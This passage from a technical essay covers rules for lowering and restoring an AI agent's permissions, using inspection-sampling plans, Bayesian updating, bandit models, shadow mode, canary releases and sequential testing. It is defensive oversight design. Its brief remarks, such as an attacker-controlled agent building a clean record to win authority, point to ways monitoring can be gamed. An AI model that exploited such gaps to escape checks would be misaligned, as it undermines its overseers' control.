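ASTM allows its plans only where inspection is quick and enough people and equipment are nearby to start checking everything at short notice. If the inspectors are not ready, production slows until they are. The company would have to keep seven idle reviewers for each one it normally uses, borrow people from other work, or let the agent's actions wait in a queue. If it does none of these, the same reviewers will check eight times as many actions and will probably miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

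The calculations above assume perfect checks, so they overstate the benefit of a full reset if reviewers hurry. ASTM has a second inspector recheck a sample of the items that the first inspectors passed. If the second inspector finds a defect, the count of good items restarts from zero and the supplier has to improve the checking. A company could do the same by having a senior reviewer recheck a few approved actions each day.

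The second objection is false alarms. An agent that errs once in 1,000 actions is sound by the standard of the earlier example, but at level 3 its reviewers will still catch an error about every 8,000 actions, or every 16 days. After a full reset, the agent needs 150 clean checks to return to the top, which takes 350 actions. Reviewers would otherwise have checked only 44 of those actions, so each false alarm adds about 106 checks, compared with 25 under the gentler rule. At $100 a check, a false alarm costs $10,600 instead of $2,500.

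Some schemes also require inspectors to stop sampling after a long enough run of bad results. The American military standard MIL-STD-105D applied to goods that arrive in batches. Inspectors started with normal inspection and had to switch to tightened inspection if they rejected two of any five consecutive batches. They could return to normal inspection after accepting five in a row. If they were still using tightened inspection after ten batches, they had to stop sampling until somebody fixed the problem.

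Brown and Rutemiller point out that unless a supplier's defect rate is zero, it must eventually lose the right to sampling by chance. Where the standard accepted a defect rate of 1 percent, a supplier at exactly that level would lose the right after 94 batches on average with samples of about 15 items, and after 1,314 batches with samples of about 117. A supplier with twice as many defects would lose it after 30 batches with the small samples and 23 with the large ones. With the small samples, the good supplier would therefore last only about three times as long as the bad one. Any rule that retires an agent after a set number of demotions will likewise eventually retire every sound agent, and if each demotion is based on only a few checks, the rule will hardly distinguish sound agents from faulty ones.

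The rules can also be too lenient, since a bad agent sometimes passes by luck. An agent that errs in 5 percent of its actions has about an 8 percent chance of passing 50 checks in a row. It can try again after each failure, so it leaves full checking after 240 checks on average. Full checking keeps a bad process's errors from getting out, but it doesn't repair the process. ASTM limits how long this stage can continue. If an inspector has checked a set number of items and still finds defects before reaching the clearance number, the supplier must correct the process, and the buyer may refuse further deliveries until it does.

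### Compromises between the rules

Under the CSP-2 plan, which Dodge and Torrey proposed in 1951, an inspector carries on sampling after the first bad item and restores full checking only if another turns up within the next *k* checks, where *k* is usually the same as the clearance number. For the sound agent above, the chance of a second error within 50 checks is about 5 percent, so the company would have a false alarm about every 11 months instead of every 16 days. It would also have time after the first error to find extra reviewers.

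Waiting for a second error slows the response to a real fault. If the error rate jumps to 10 percent while reviewers check one action in eight, about 14 errors get through before they catch the second, compared with seven before they catch the first. Dodge and Torrey's CSP-3 plan reduces this delay by having the inspector check the four items immediately after the first defect. At an error rate of 10 percent, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of the four is bad, and full checking then starts at once. This lowers the average number of missed errors to between 11 and 12. Four extra reviews every 16 days add almost no work for a company with a sound agent, so CSP-3 is probably the better of the two plans for agents.

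*Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, changes what happens to unchecked items. One of its plans divides production into groups and has the inspector check one item from each. If that item is bad, the inspector checks the rest of its group and also returns to full checking. A reviewer who checked one action in eight and caught an error would go back over the other seven in that group. This works for actions that can still be reversed, such as changes to an account balance, and it might also show whether the error was isolated.

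Other plans let the inspector tolerate a set number of defects, or respond in two stages, first with more sampling and then with full checking. According to Hryniewicz, plans that keep a running score of recent results, a form of sequential testing, return to full checking less often for the same limit on missed defects.

More complicated rules do not always perform better. Critics, especially Japanese manufacturers, thought the inspection standard MIL-STD-105D was too hard on suppliers of acceptable quality. In *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics*, Brown and Rutemiller compared the standard with a modification adopted in Japan and a simpler one of their own. Their version tightened inspection if a second rejection followed within four batches of the first, and dropped a table of defect limits that suppliers had to meet before moving to reduced inspection.

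In one plan with an acceptable defect rate of 0.4 percent, inspectors would accept 94.7 percent of batches at that rate under the original rules, 93.3 percent under the Japanese rules and 96.8 percent under the simpler rules. At three times that rate, they would accept about 24 percent under both the original and the simpler rules, and 17 percent under the Japanese rules. The simpler rules had almost no advantage when Brown and Rutemiller left out reduced inspection, so the improvement came from making it easier for good suppliers to earn reduced inspection, not from a milder response to failures.

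ASTM rules out most of these compromises for critical defects, meaning those likely to endanger people or to stop a major piece of equipment from working. Inspectors may not use CSP-2 for these defects, or the standard's multi-level plan, even though that plan restores full checking after a single defect. The buyer can insist that every item be inspected. At the lightest level of the three-level case, an average of seven critical errors would get through before a reviewer caught one, and no response to the eighth would undo them. If an agent's error could kill someone or destroy the only copy of a company's data, a person should review every such action, however good the agent's record.

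### A simulation of sudden and gradual decline

A simulation from November 2026 compares how quickly different rules cut an AI agent's authority. In Shihab and colleagues' scheme, authority rises slowly, but a sharp fall in the readiness score immediately drops the agent to the level matching its new score rather than to zero. The average decline in the simulation was about 0.31, or roughly two levels, so this rule falls between a single step down and a full reset.

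Shihab and colleagues compared it with a symmetric rule, which needs three low scores in a row to lower the level and three high scores in a row to raise it. They generated 100 artificial histories of 100 intervals each, in which the agent's condition worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. The scores were synthetic and the levels had no permissions attached, so the results show how the rules respond to scores but don't measure how much harm they would prevent.

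When the decline was sudden, the asymmetric rule cut authority in the same interval as the decline in every history, and the symmetric rule did so two intervals later. The asymmetric rule also gave the first promotion sooner after recovery began, after an average of 10.7 intervals rather than 17.1. But the agent probably had more levels to regain under that rule. The symmetric rule often left the agent at a higher level than its score supported, and the next promotion from there required a higher score. In 65 of the 99 histories that allowed a comparison, both rules gave the first promotion at the same time.

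The results changed when Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over several intervals. They counted for how many of the 20 intervals before recovery the agent had more authority than its score supported:

| Length of the decline | Asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
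| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

The asymmetric rule did about as well as no rule when the decline was gradual. When the decline took 10 or 20 intervals, none of the 100 histories contained a drop sharp enough to trigger a cut. The figures improve slightly for the slowest decline only because the score takes longer to fall below the level the agent already holds. The symmetric rule compares the score with a fixed boundary, so it eventually lowers the level however slowly the score falls. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining the two triggers, with an immediate cut after a sharp drop and a slower one whenever the score stays too low, but they have not tested this.

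The inspection plans avoid this weakness because they respond to each error a reviewer catches. If an agent's error rate rises from 0.1 to 10 percent over a month, reviewers at level 3 will go from catching one error every 16 days to several a day, and each one triggers a demotion. A company that uses a readiness score could get the same protection by adding a rule that any confirmed error lowers the level, whatever the score.

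Under both kinds of rule, an agent's level depends on its history as well as its present condition. In an earlier part of the same research, two simulated agents with identical trust, stability and risk ended up at levels 0 and 3 because they had arrived at those levels and the rule didn't change them. An overseer therefore can't conclude that an agent at level 3 is in better condition than one at level 0.

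## Setting permissions by Bayesian updating

Under the fixed rules, an error lowers an agent's permissions by the same amount whether it has worked cleanly for a week or a year. The trust score that Suresh and Gao propose also falls by the same percentage at each anomaly, no matter how many normal outcomes came before it. Under Bayesian updating, the agent's record affects *p*, the probability that its next action does harm. If a check costs $100 and the loss *H* from a missed error is $5,000, as in the earlier example, the agent keeps its permission as long as *p* is no higher than 2 percent. Whether one failure raises *p* above 2 percent depends mostly on whether the overseer allows for the possibility that the agent has changed.

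### A long record and one failure

The simplest model gives the agent a fixed but unknown failure rate. Each run (one action whose outcome somebody has checked) fails with the same probability, whatever happened in the others. The overseer starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. By Laplace's rule, the expected failure rate is then

(failures + 1) ÷ (runs + 2)

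Statisticians call the model beta-binomial, because the overseer's uncertainty about the failure rate follows a curve known as a beta distribution.

After 1,000 clean runs, the expected failure rate is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent. If the next run fails, the rate rises to 2/1,003, or about 0.2 percent. The expected harm from one unchecked action rises from $5 to $10, still far below the $100 cost of a check, so the agent keeps its permission. A new agent would need 48 clean runs to earn the same permission, close to the clearance number of 50 used earlier.

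But in this model the experienced agent would have to fail 20 times in a row before it lost the permission. A sensible overseer would act much sooner, because a few failures in a row suggest that the agent has changed since it earned its record. The model can't account for such a change because it assumes a constant failure rate.

### Allowing for a change in the agent

Suppose that there was a one-in-1,000 chance that the agent had changed for the worse by the time of the failed run, and that a changed agent fails 20 percent of the time. Out of a million agents with this record, 1,000 would have changed, and 200 of those would fail on the next run. Of the 999,000 unchanged agents, about 997 would fail. So 200 of the 1,197 failures, or 17 percent, would come from changed agents.

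The expected failure rate is now 0.17 × 20 percent plus 0.83 × 0.2 percent, or about 3.5 percent. An unchecked action has an expected harm of about $175, so the agent loses its permission. The record and the failure are the same as before, and the result differs only because this model includes a one-in-1,000 possibility that the first model left out.

| Probability of a change, before the failure | After the failure | Expected failure rate |
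|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 13.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 19.1% |

The agent loses its permission if the prior probability of a change was above about one in 2,000. In the model without a change, ten failures in a row would raise the expected failure rate to only 1.1 percent. The prior probability of a change therefore matters much more than the number of failures.

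A longer clean record can make the response to a failure harsher. After 10,000 clean runs, an unchanged agent would hardly ever fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the agent has changed. With the same one-in-1,000 prior, the failure raises the probability of a change to 67 percent and the expected failure rate to 13 percent, compared with 0.02 percent in the model that doesn't allow for a change.

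The timing of failures matters too. If the agent with 1,000 clean runs fails twice in a row, the probability of a change rises from 17 to 95 percent. Two failures several hundred runs apart would be much weaker evidence, because the clean runs between them count against a change.

The effect of a failure on the agent's other permissions depends on the prior for a common cause. If the overseer keeps a separate record for each permission and treats the records as independent, a failed production write leaves the estimate for log reading at 0.1 percent. If the overseer assumes that every change would affect both permissions, the estimate for log reading rises to 3.4 percent, almost as high as for the permission that failed. If half of all changes would affect both, it rises to 1.8 percent. The overseer may therefore withdraw every permission, as in a full reset, or only one, depending on how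 likely a common cause seemed before the failure.

### Scores that forget

Some designers account for change by giving old evidence less weight. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026), a proposal for multi-agent systems, computes a trust score from counts of successes and failures, and multiplies the past counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.99, the count of successes never grows much beyond 100, so a single failure after a long clean record puts the estimated failure rate at about 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

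The scheme can also give failures extra weight. If each one counts three times, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time ends up with a trust score of 0.75. This is deliberate, but it makes the score a poor estimate of *p*. *H* already accounts for the harm a failure does, so the extra weight counts part of that harm twice.

Schachter's *Earned Autonomy* describes a working system of this kind, which a game developer built to manage AI agents that sort support tickets, file expenses and write to publishers. Each agent has a separate record for each type of task. A rejected draft counts as two failures, and a draft that the user rewrites heavily before approving it counts as half a failure. Before Schachter added the rule about rewrites, agents gained autonomy on work that users were quietly correcting.

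The system also considers how much evidence lies behind a score. An agent with 8 successes and no failures has the same expected success rate, 90 percent, as one with 89 successes and 9 failures, but only the second has a long enough record to act alone. Although the next action is equally risky with either agent, the system checks the first more because each check reveals more about it.

After a provider updated its model, the quality of an agent's emails to publishers fell, and within two weeks the system withdrew the agent's right to send them without review. Schachter credits the forgetting factor, which shrinks a record by 5 percent a day. But as the article describes it, the factor applies only to types of task with no new result in the past week. An agent that began failing at a task it did every day would keep its full record, so its old successes would hide the decline for longer.

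### Taking the worst prior

An overseer may not be able to justify any complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability engineers have developed since 2011, requires only a few beliefs. It uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the software.

Suppose the overseer is 75 percent sure that the agent fails in at most one run in 10,000, and wants to know how confident to be that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000. The worst prior consistent with this belief assigns 75 percent probability to a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate the belief allows, and 25 percent to a rate of one in 1,000, at which the agent just misses the target but can still produce long clean records. After 1,000 clean runs, the overseer can be 88 percent confident that the agent meets the target, and after 3,000, 98 percent confident.

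If the agent then fails once, that confidence drops to zero. The overseer said only that the failure rate was probably below one in 10,000, which allows for a rate of zero. The worst prior now puts the whole 75 percent on a rate of zero, which the failure rules out. To avoid this, the overseer has to add a lower limit on the failure rate. If the overseer is certain that the rate is at least one in a million, the confidence after 1,000 clean runs and one failure is a little under 1 percent, and it takes about 7,800 clean runs in all to get back to 88 percent.

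*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the general solution for software that has failed any number of times. In the paper's example, an assessor wants to know how many runs it takes to be 99 percent confident that the next 46 will be free of failures. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into three ranges, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, and gives each range the same probability as a uniform prior would.

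| Failures so far | Total runs needed, uniform prior | Total runs needed, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The worst prior requires five to ten times as many runs. The first failure adds about 5,000 runs in either case, so most of the difference comes from the assessor's initial caution, not the response to the failure.

Salako and Muhammad also proved that any failure limits how far confidence can recover. If *y* is the upper end of the middle range and *m* is the number of future runs, the confidence that all of them will be clean cannot exceed (1 − *y*)^*m*. With *y* at one in 10,000 and *m* at 1,000, the limit is 90 percent, however long the agent works without another failure. If the assessor gave probabilities for only two ranges, the limit is zero.

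Salako and Muhammad expect people to find zero too pessimistic, and reply that it reflects how little the assessor was prepared to assert. That is a fair defence when the method is used to test evidence for a nuclear shutdown system. When used to set permissions, the method has the same drawback as maximin, because an overseer with few firm beliefs would withdraw all permissions after every failure.

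The results are also hard to combine. The worst prior differs from one question to another, so an overseer who adds up conservative answers for several permissions may be relying on assumptions that cannot all be true. Like other worst-case rules, the method is best kept for permissions that could cause an unbearable loss.

### When runs are not independent

All the models so far assume that runs are independent, but an agent's runs often are not. If its 1,000 clean runs consist of 50 nearly identical updates for each of 20 customers, they may provide little more evidence than 20 independent runs. The expected failure rate would then be 1/22, or 4.5 percent, and the agent would not have earned its permission.

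*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. If this probability is higher than the overall failure rate, failures and successes both come in clusters. In the extreme case, every run has the same outcome as the first. Software with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99 percent chance of passing every test, whether it ran ten tests or ten million.

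Salako and Zhao found that as clean runs accumulate, conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. This eventually happens if the assessor gives any probability to clustering. After enough clean runs, even a very low failure rate becomes an unlikely explanation, because the software should have failed by then. Clustered successes remain a possible explanation, since the tests may all have been easy or the checker may be missing failures.

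*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that even a slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusions drawn from them. After 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who is sure the tests are independent can be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 21,000. An assessor who thinks there is a 0.35 percent chance of clustering can be 99 percent confident only that the rate is below one in ten. The exception is software that might contain no faults, for which clean runs never reduce confidence. Few people would claim that an AI agent might be free of faults, and Salako and Zhao rule out that possibility for self-driving cars because they depend on machine learning.

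A few failures can help, because a record with both failures and successes rules out the most pessimistic explanation, that every run must match the first. Enough further clean runs can then bring confidence close to certainty, though each extra failure greatly increases the number required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. But confidence stays at zero whatever happens next if the failures were isolated and the assessor initially suspected clustering at least as strongly as they believed that the software met its design goal.

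An overseer should not conclude that an agent is safer for having failed, only that more clean runs of the same kind cannot show whether the checks work. The company could test the checks directly by planting known errors among the actions its reviewers see. If reviewers catch nearly all of them, a faulty checker is no longer a plausible explanation for the clean record.

### Breakdowns as information

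So far the overseer has weighed the consequences of each action separately. But letting an agent work also produces evidence about it, which can improve later decisions. Economists study this trade-off with bandit models, named after slot machines, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options and learns about an option by choosing it.

In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady (2015) consider a safe machine with a known running cost and a risky machine that may be good or bad. The risky machine costs less than the safe one if it is good and more if it is bad, because a bad machine breaks down more often. The user becomes a little more optimistic about the risky machine each day it runs without a breakdown, and abruptly more pessimistic after each breakdown. Their example is the lithium-ion battery in airliners. Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350 after a series of incidents in which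 lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

The best policy is a cutoff in belief. The user should keep the risky machine as long as the probability that it is bad is no higher than a certain figure. If a good machine never breaks down, a single breakdown proves that the machine is bad, and the user should abandon it for good. For one user, the cutoff in this case is

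(*r* + *λ*) × *s* ÷ ((*r* × *h* + *s*) × *λ*)

where *s* is the daily cost of the safe machine, *h* is the cost of a breakdown, *λ* is the daily rate at which a bad machine breaks down, and *r* is the daily rate at which the user discounts the future.

Suppose the company would pay people $2,000 a day to do the agent's work, and a faulty agent would lose $500,000 about once every ten days. With a discount rate of 1 percent a day, roughly equivalent to expecting the job to last another 100 days, the company should withdraw the agent when the probability that it is faulty reaches 31 percent. If the company considered only each day's costs, it would withdraw the agent at 4 percent. The cutoff is higher over the whole job because a sound agent would save $200,000, while the company could dismiss a faulty one after its first loss.

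However, 31 percent is far too lenient if the company can test the agent on a copy of its system, because the formula assumes that the company can learn about the agent only by risking the $500,000.

If sound agents also fail sometimes, one failure doesn't prove that an agent is faulty, and the company may do best to keep using it. Suppose a sound agent loses $500,000 about once every 1,000 days. The probability of a fault at which the company should remove the agent then falls to about 25 percent, and each failure multiplies the odds of a fault by 100. If the company initially put the chance of a fault at one in 1,000, the first failure raises it to 9 percent, so the company keeps the agent. An initial estimate of one in 100 would rise to 50 percent, and the company would remove it.

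Once the user switches to the safe machine, they get no new evidence about the risky one, so their confidence in it can't recover. An agent at level 0 would be in the same position if it had no exercises or checked actions.

Several companies that use the same agent can learn from each other's breakdowns. If ten companies in the original example acted together and all stopped at the first breakdown, the cutoff would rise from 31 to 81 percent, because they would find a fault ten times as fast and only one of them would suffer the loss. This assumes that only one company has a breakdown at a time, which would not hold if a bad update hit all ten at once.

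Companies that act separately have a reason to let others go first. Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, analysed the case where everyone sees the breakdowns but nobody sees who is using the risky option. Each user waits for a random time before trying it, so a long period without breakdowns could mean either that the option is safe or that nobody else has started. All of them would do better if they could see one another's choices, which is an argument for sharing records of use as well as incident reports.

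### Where the priors come from

The most common complaint about Bayesian methods is that people invent the priors. In the change model, the decision depends on a one-in-1,000 figure that the company could not have measured. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that turning evidence into prior beliefs remains an open problem for every Bayesian approach, including their own.

For a single decision, though, the overseer only needs to judge whether the chance of a change was above or below one in 2,000. The log of changes to the agent is often enough for that. If one model update in 50 has caused a fault in the past and the agent fails just after an update, the prior is 2 percent and the failure raises the probability to 80 percent. If nobody has altered the agent, its tools or its data for months, the prior may be well below one in 2,000.

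When the log is not enough to settle the question, the overseer can try a range of priors. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for the failure rates of language-model agents, with a separate estimate for each area of work. It draws 32 settings from a set of reasonable priors and reports the lowest and highest resulting average failure rates. This range reflects uncertainty about the prior, but not the chance variation in a small sample. If the company can say only that the chance of a change was between one in 100,000 and one in 100, the agent's expected failure rate ranges from 0.24 to 13.5 percent. The 2 percent limit falls within that range, so the company should investigate before deciding.

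A fixed rule still relies on an unstated assumption about the chance of a change. Given a record of 1,000 clean runs and the costs above, an overseer who withdraws the permission after every failure is acting as if that chance were always above one in 2,000, while one who never withdraws it is acting as if it were always below. With Bayesian updating, the overseer at least has to write the figure down, where a colleague can dispute it.

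### Records earned by an earlier version

An agent's record may belong to a version that no longer exists. Salako and Zhao's two-unknown model assumes a constant failure rate, so it cannot account for updates that add or remove faults. Zhang and Zhang argue more broadly that past success is evidence of competence but does not show that an agent can resist planted instructions, that a new tool has the same effects as the old one, or that a successor deserves the trust placed in its predecessor.

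They list six kinds of change that can make an old permission out of date:

- the model, instructions, skills or memory
- the tools and credentials
- the other agents to which it delegates work
- the phase of the task
- the sources of text that influence it
- the controls around it, such as a sandbox or an approval rule

A change of phase is easy to miss because the agent can stay the same. If the company's agent has only ever tested changes and now starts submitting them to production, its clean record comes from work in which a mistake would have done very little harm.

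One reply is that the overseer can keep part of the record after an update to the agent, for example by counting 1,000 clean runs as only 100. This raises the expected failure rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, and a single failure would then raise it to 1.9 percent, just below the break-even point. Schachter's system similarly increases the uncertainty in an agent's scores whenever the underlying model changes. The size of the discount is a matter of judgment, but a small change to the instructions probably warrants a smaller discount than a new model does.

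A repair raises the same question, since the company will want to believe that the fault has gone. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the old record, including the failure, and assuming that the repair achieved nothing is more cautious than discarding the record and starting again. In the uniform-prior example, starting again requires 4,602 clean runs. Keeping the record requires 9,229 runs in total, and since the failure must have come by run 4,602, at least 4,627 of those runs must come after it.

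Zhang and Zhang propose that a user granting a permission should list the kinds of change under which it stays in force and set a limit on what the agent may ever do under it. Any change not on the list suspends the permission, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. Good performance can earn the agent more authority below the limit, but however long its record, only a new decision by the user can raise the limit.

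Critics of Bayesian updating object mainly that the agent often produces the evidence. It may run the tests, write the logs and choose which tasks to attempt, so an agent under an attacker's control could build up a good record to gain more authority. A Bayesian overseer can partly answer this objection by counting only runs that somebody else selected and checked. But even from 1,000 honestly checked runs, the overseer learns almost nothing about how the agent responds to planted instructions if none of the runs contained any.

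The two approaches are compatible, because Zhang and Zhang object only to letting performance raise the limit, not to gradual increases beneath it. The company could fix the cap on balance changes at $100 and use Bayesian updating to decide whether the agent may make any changes within that cap without review. The cap would limit *H*, so an error in the estimate of *p* would do less damage.

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed its ceiling if a monitor outside its control intercepts every action and never underestimates what the action will do. They have not yet measured how often their rule would suspend an agent after a harmless change. Binding a permission to an exact copy of the agent would catch every alteration, but an agent that saves a note to memory after each task would need a new permission each time.

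## Restoring permissions in stages

A full reset protects a company from a faulty agent, but it can also keep the company from learning that an agent was sound. Suppose 100 companies each have a sound agent that errs on average once in 1,000 actions, and each company permanently withdraws all permissions after the first error. About 63 of the agents will have lost their permissions after 1,000 actions, and about 95 after 3,000. None of these companies will discover its mistake, because an agent without permissions produces no new evidence, whereas a company that wrongly trusts a faulty agent will find out when the agent fails again.

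Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that people and organizations that repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that look worse at first than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and new options. Learning more slowly reduces the bias, but people then stay longer with options that really are bad.

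A partial withdrawal has a milder form of the same problem. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which someone twice tries an option whose true average payoff is zero. They try it ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they don't. The final average is below zero 59 percent of the time, because fewer later results dilute a bad start. Bayesian learners get the right answer on average, but Denrell proves that in the standard case most of them still end up too pessimistic.

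The bias reverses if a bad start leads to more trials instead of fewer. Under the sampling plans for production lines, reviewers check more of an agent's actions after an error, so they correct an unfair demotion sooner than they notice that a good record was luck. An overseer can get the same benefit after a full reset by taking away the agent's authority but still giving it work.

### Evidence from an agent without authority

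The easiest way to gather evidence is replay, in which the company gives the agent old tasks on a copy of the ordering system and compares its actions with the correct ones. It can run thousands of tasks in a day without affecting any customer's record. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run online services, points out that replay uses a realistic mix of tasks but benefits from hindsight. The company knows the right answer to an old task only because somebody has already worked it out. If the agent takes different steps from the original ones, the old records may not show what would have happened next.

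The copy also has to be separate from the live system. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for software operators, warns that artificial requests to a billing system can lead to real charges on customers' cards.

Passing the tasks that engineers used to repair an agent is poor evidence that the repair worked. If they rewrite its instructions until it passes 200 replayed tasks, they may have fitted the instructions to those 200. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore requires a test on tasks that nobody has used to build or adjust the agent. If the agent fails this test and engineers change it again, they need another unused set. Lonkar also recommends comparing each new version with a fixed earlier one, because comparing it only with the last version can miss a series of small losses.

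The next source is live work on which the agent can propose actions but not take them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this arrangement, called shadow mode, before any trial in a safety-critical system. The new system records what it would have done while the existing one continues to act. At the company, a clerk would update each balance as usual, and somebody would later compare the clerk's entry with the agent's. This takes a clerk's time but risks nothing. However, it tests long tasks badly, because once the clerk does something different from what the agent proposed, the situation that the agent's second step was meant for never arises.

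Alternatively, the clerk can carry out the agent's proposals. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that finds gaps in a company's data and recommends repairs, which people then make. This tests the agent on whole tasks, but a clerk who sees the agent's proposal first may approve a wrong one out of habit. Shadow mode reveals errors better because the clerk has to reach an answer independently.

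The last source is real work with little at stake. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. The company could let the agent correct balances by up to $10. This is a good trial if the company suspects that the agent confuses similar customer numbers, because the agent has to match the same numbers for a $10 correction as for a $10,000 one. Letting the agent rewrite delivery notes would be just as safe but would show much less about the suspected fault.

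The survey also found less evidence for agents with more authority, because testing an agent's real actions exposes customers to its errors. Of the 22 systems it examined, only two could make changes to a service on their own. One had been tested with 20 engineers on five incidents, and the other only in simulated environments. Under the survey's rule, a test is evidence only for the level of authority at which it took place, so 1,000 good proposals don't show that an agent can safely act alone.

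Some designs also use these stages to withdraw permissions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a proposal for robots and other systems with replaceable AI parts, distinguishes between immediate removal, a return to shadow mode, and restriction to lower-risk settings. An agent in shadow mode can do no more harm than one at level 0, and the company continues to learn about it.

### Canary deployment

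An agent that does well in shadow mode can then take on a small share of the real work. Software teams call this a canary release. One part of a service gets the new version, while the rest, the control, keeps the old one. In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20 percent of its requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic, so 1 percent of all requests fail.

The trial has to last long enough to include a typical mix of work. Google recommends including at least one complete unit of work and some busy hours, since some faults appear only under heavy load. If the agent reconciles accounts at the end of each month, a trial in the first week doesn't test that task. Rare tasks are harder to cover. If one action in 1,000 merges two customer accounts, a trial of 400 actions will probably include no merges. The company should withhold permission to merge accounts until it has tested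 merges separately.

A comparison group helps the overseer tell whether the agent or something else changed the error rate. Google considers it risky to compare a service before and after a change, because so much else varies over time. If the overseer restores the agent's permission during a holiday sale that doubles orders, they might blame the agent for errors the sale caused. Randomly assigning some customers to the agent and others to clerks would be better. Assigning by customer also keeps the two groups separate. If the agent and a clerk took turns on one record, the agent's mistake could make the clerk's next entry wrong.

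ACM Queue's *canary analysis* (2018) describes a Google service that tests only whether the canary, the new release on trial, is meaningfully worse than the control. That is enough for a new release because it replaces something people already accept. For a failed agent, the overseer also needs an absolute limit on the error rate. Suppose the agent is compared with clerks who get 3 percent of balances wrong because the customer list is out of date. An agent with the same error rate would pass the comparison but still be unfit to work without review.

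The overseer should decide before the trial what will end it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic triggers such as an alert about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool calls. When a trigger stops the trial, the agent can go back to shadow mode, as *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends, and return after new replay and canary results. Google advises running one canary at a time. If a company restores two permissions on the same day and errors rise, it may not know which one to withdraw.

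Newer practice divides the trial into stages. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a first stage, lasting a few hours to a day, that is meant to catch only severe failures, such as a fivefold increase in crashes. The release then goes to 10, 50 and 100 percent of users, with closer comparisons as the groups grow. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that CloudKitchens, which rents kitchens to delivery restaurants, puts more than 80 percent of its service releases through a canary. Dauginis and Chen expect the practice to matter more as AI writes more of the code. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

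These figures come from ordinary software, where an operator can usually withdraw a bad release before it does much damage. A canary offers less protection when a single action can't be undone, and Google excludes events such as data leaks from its calculation.

### How many clean runs are enough

A short trial without failures is weak evidence that an agent's failure rate is low. If an agent fails in 0.1 percent of runs, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 runs, the figure used earlier. After that many clean runs, an overseer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. Reaching the same confidence takes about 4,700 runs if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

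By the same calculation, the clearance number of 50 used earlier supports only a failure rate below 5.8 percent. A rule of thumb from tianpan.co promotes an agent if its error rate on write operations stays below 0.5 percent over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever comes later. An agent that makes 500 writes in 30 days can therefore have at most two errors. It would pass about 12 percent of the time if its true error rate were 1 percent, twice the limit, and more than half the time if its true rate were exactly at the limit. The rule is much stricter for an agent that makes 500 writes a day, because it must stay below the limit over 15,000 writes.

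Requiring 3,000 clean runs has the opposite problem, since it rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs fails half as often as the standard allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. Even an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs would be rejected about a quarter of the time. The requirement also ignores how quickly the evidence comes in. Three failures in the first 20 runs are enough to decide against an agent without running the other 2,980.

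### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, compares two possible failure rates. After each run, the tester uses the results so far to decide whether to accept the agent, reject it or continue testing. For example, a company could use the test to distinguish a sound agent that fails in 0.1 percent of runs from a faulty one that fails in 1 percent, allowing a 5 percent chance of error in each direction.

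The overseer tracks how many times more likely the results are from a faulty agent than from a sound one. This ratio starts at 1. A failure is ten times as likely from the faulty agent, so it multiplies the ratio by 10. A clean run is slightly less likely from the faulty agent, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.99 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.991. The agent passes when the ratio falls to 1/19 and fails when it reaches 19. The 19 comes from 0.95 ÷ 0.05, and smaller permitted error rates would move both limits further from 1.

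With *d* failures, the number of clean runs needed to pass is

(ln 19 + *d* × ln 10) ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 325 + 254 × *d*

| Failures so far | Clean runs needed to pass | Agent fails the test if this failure comes by |
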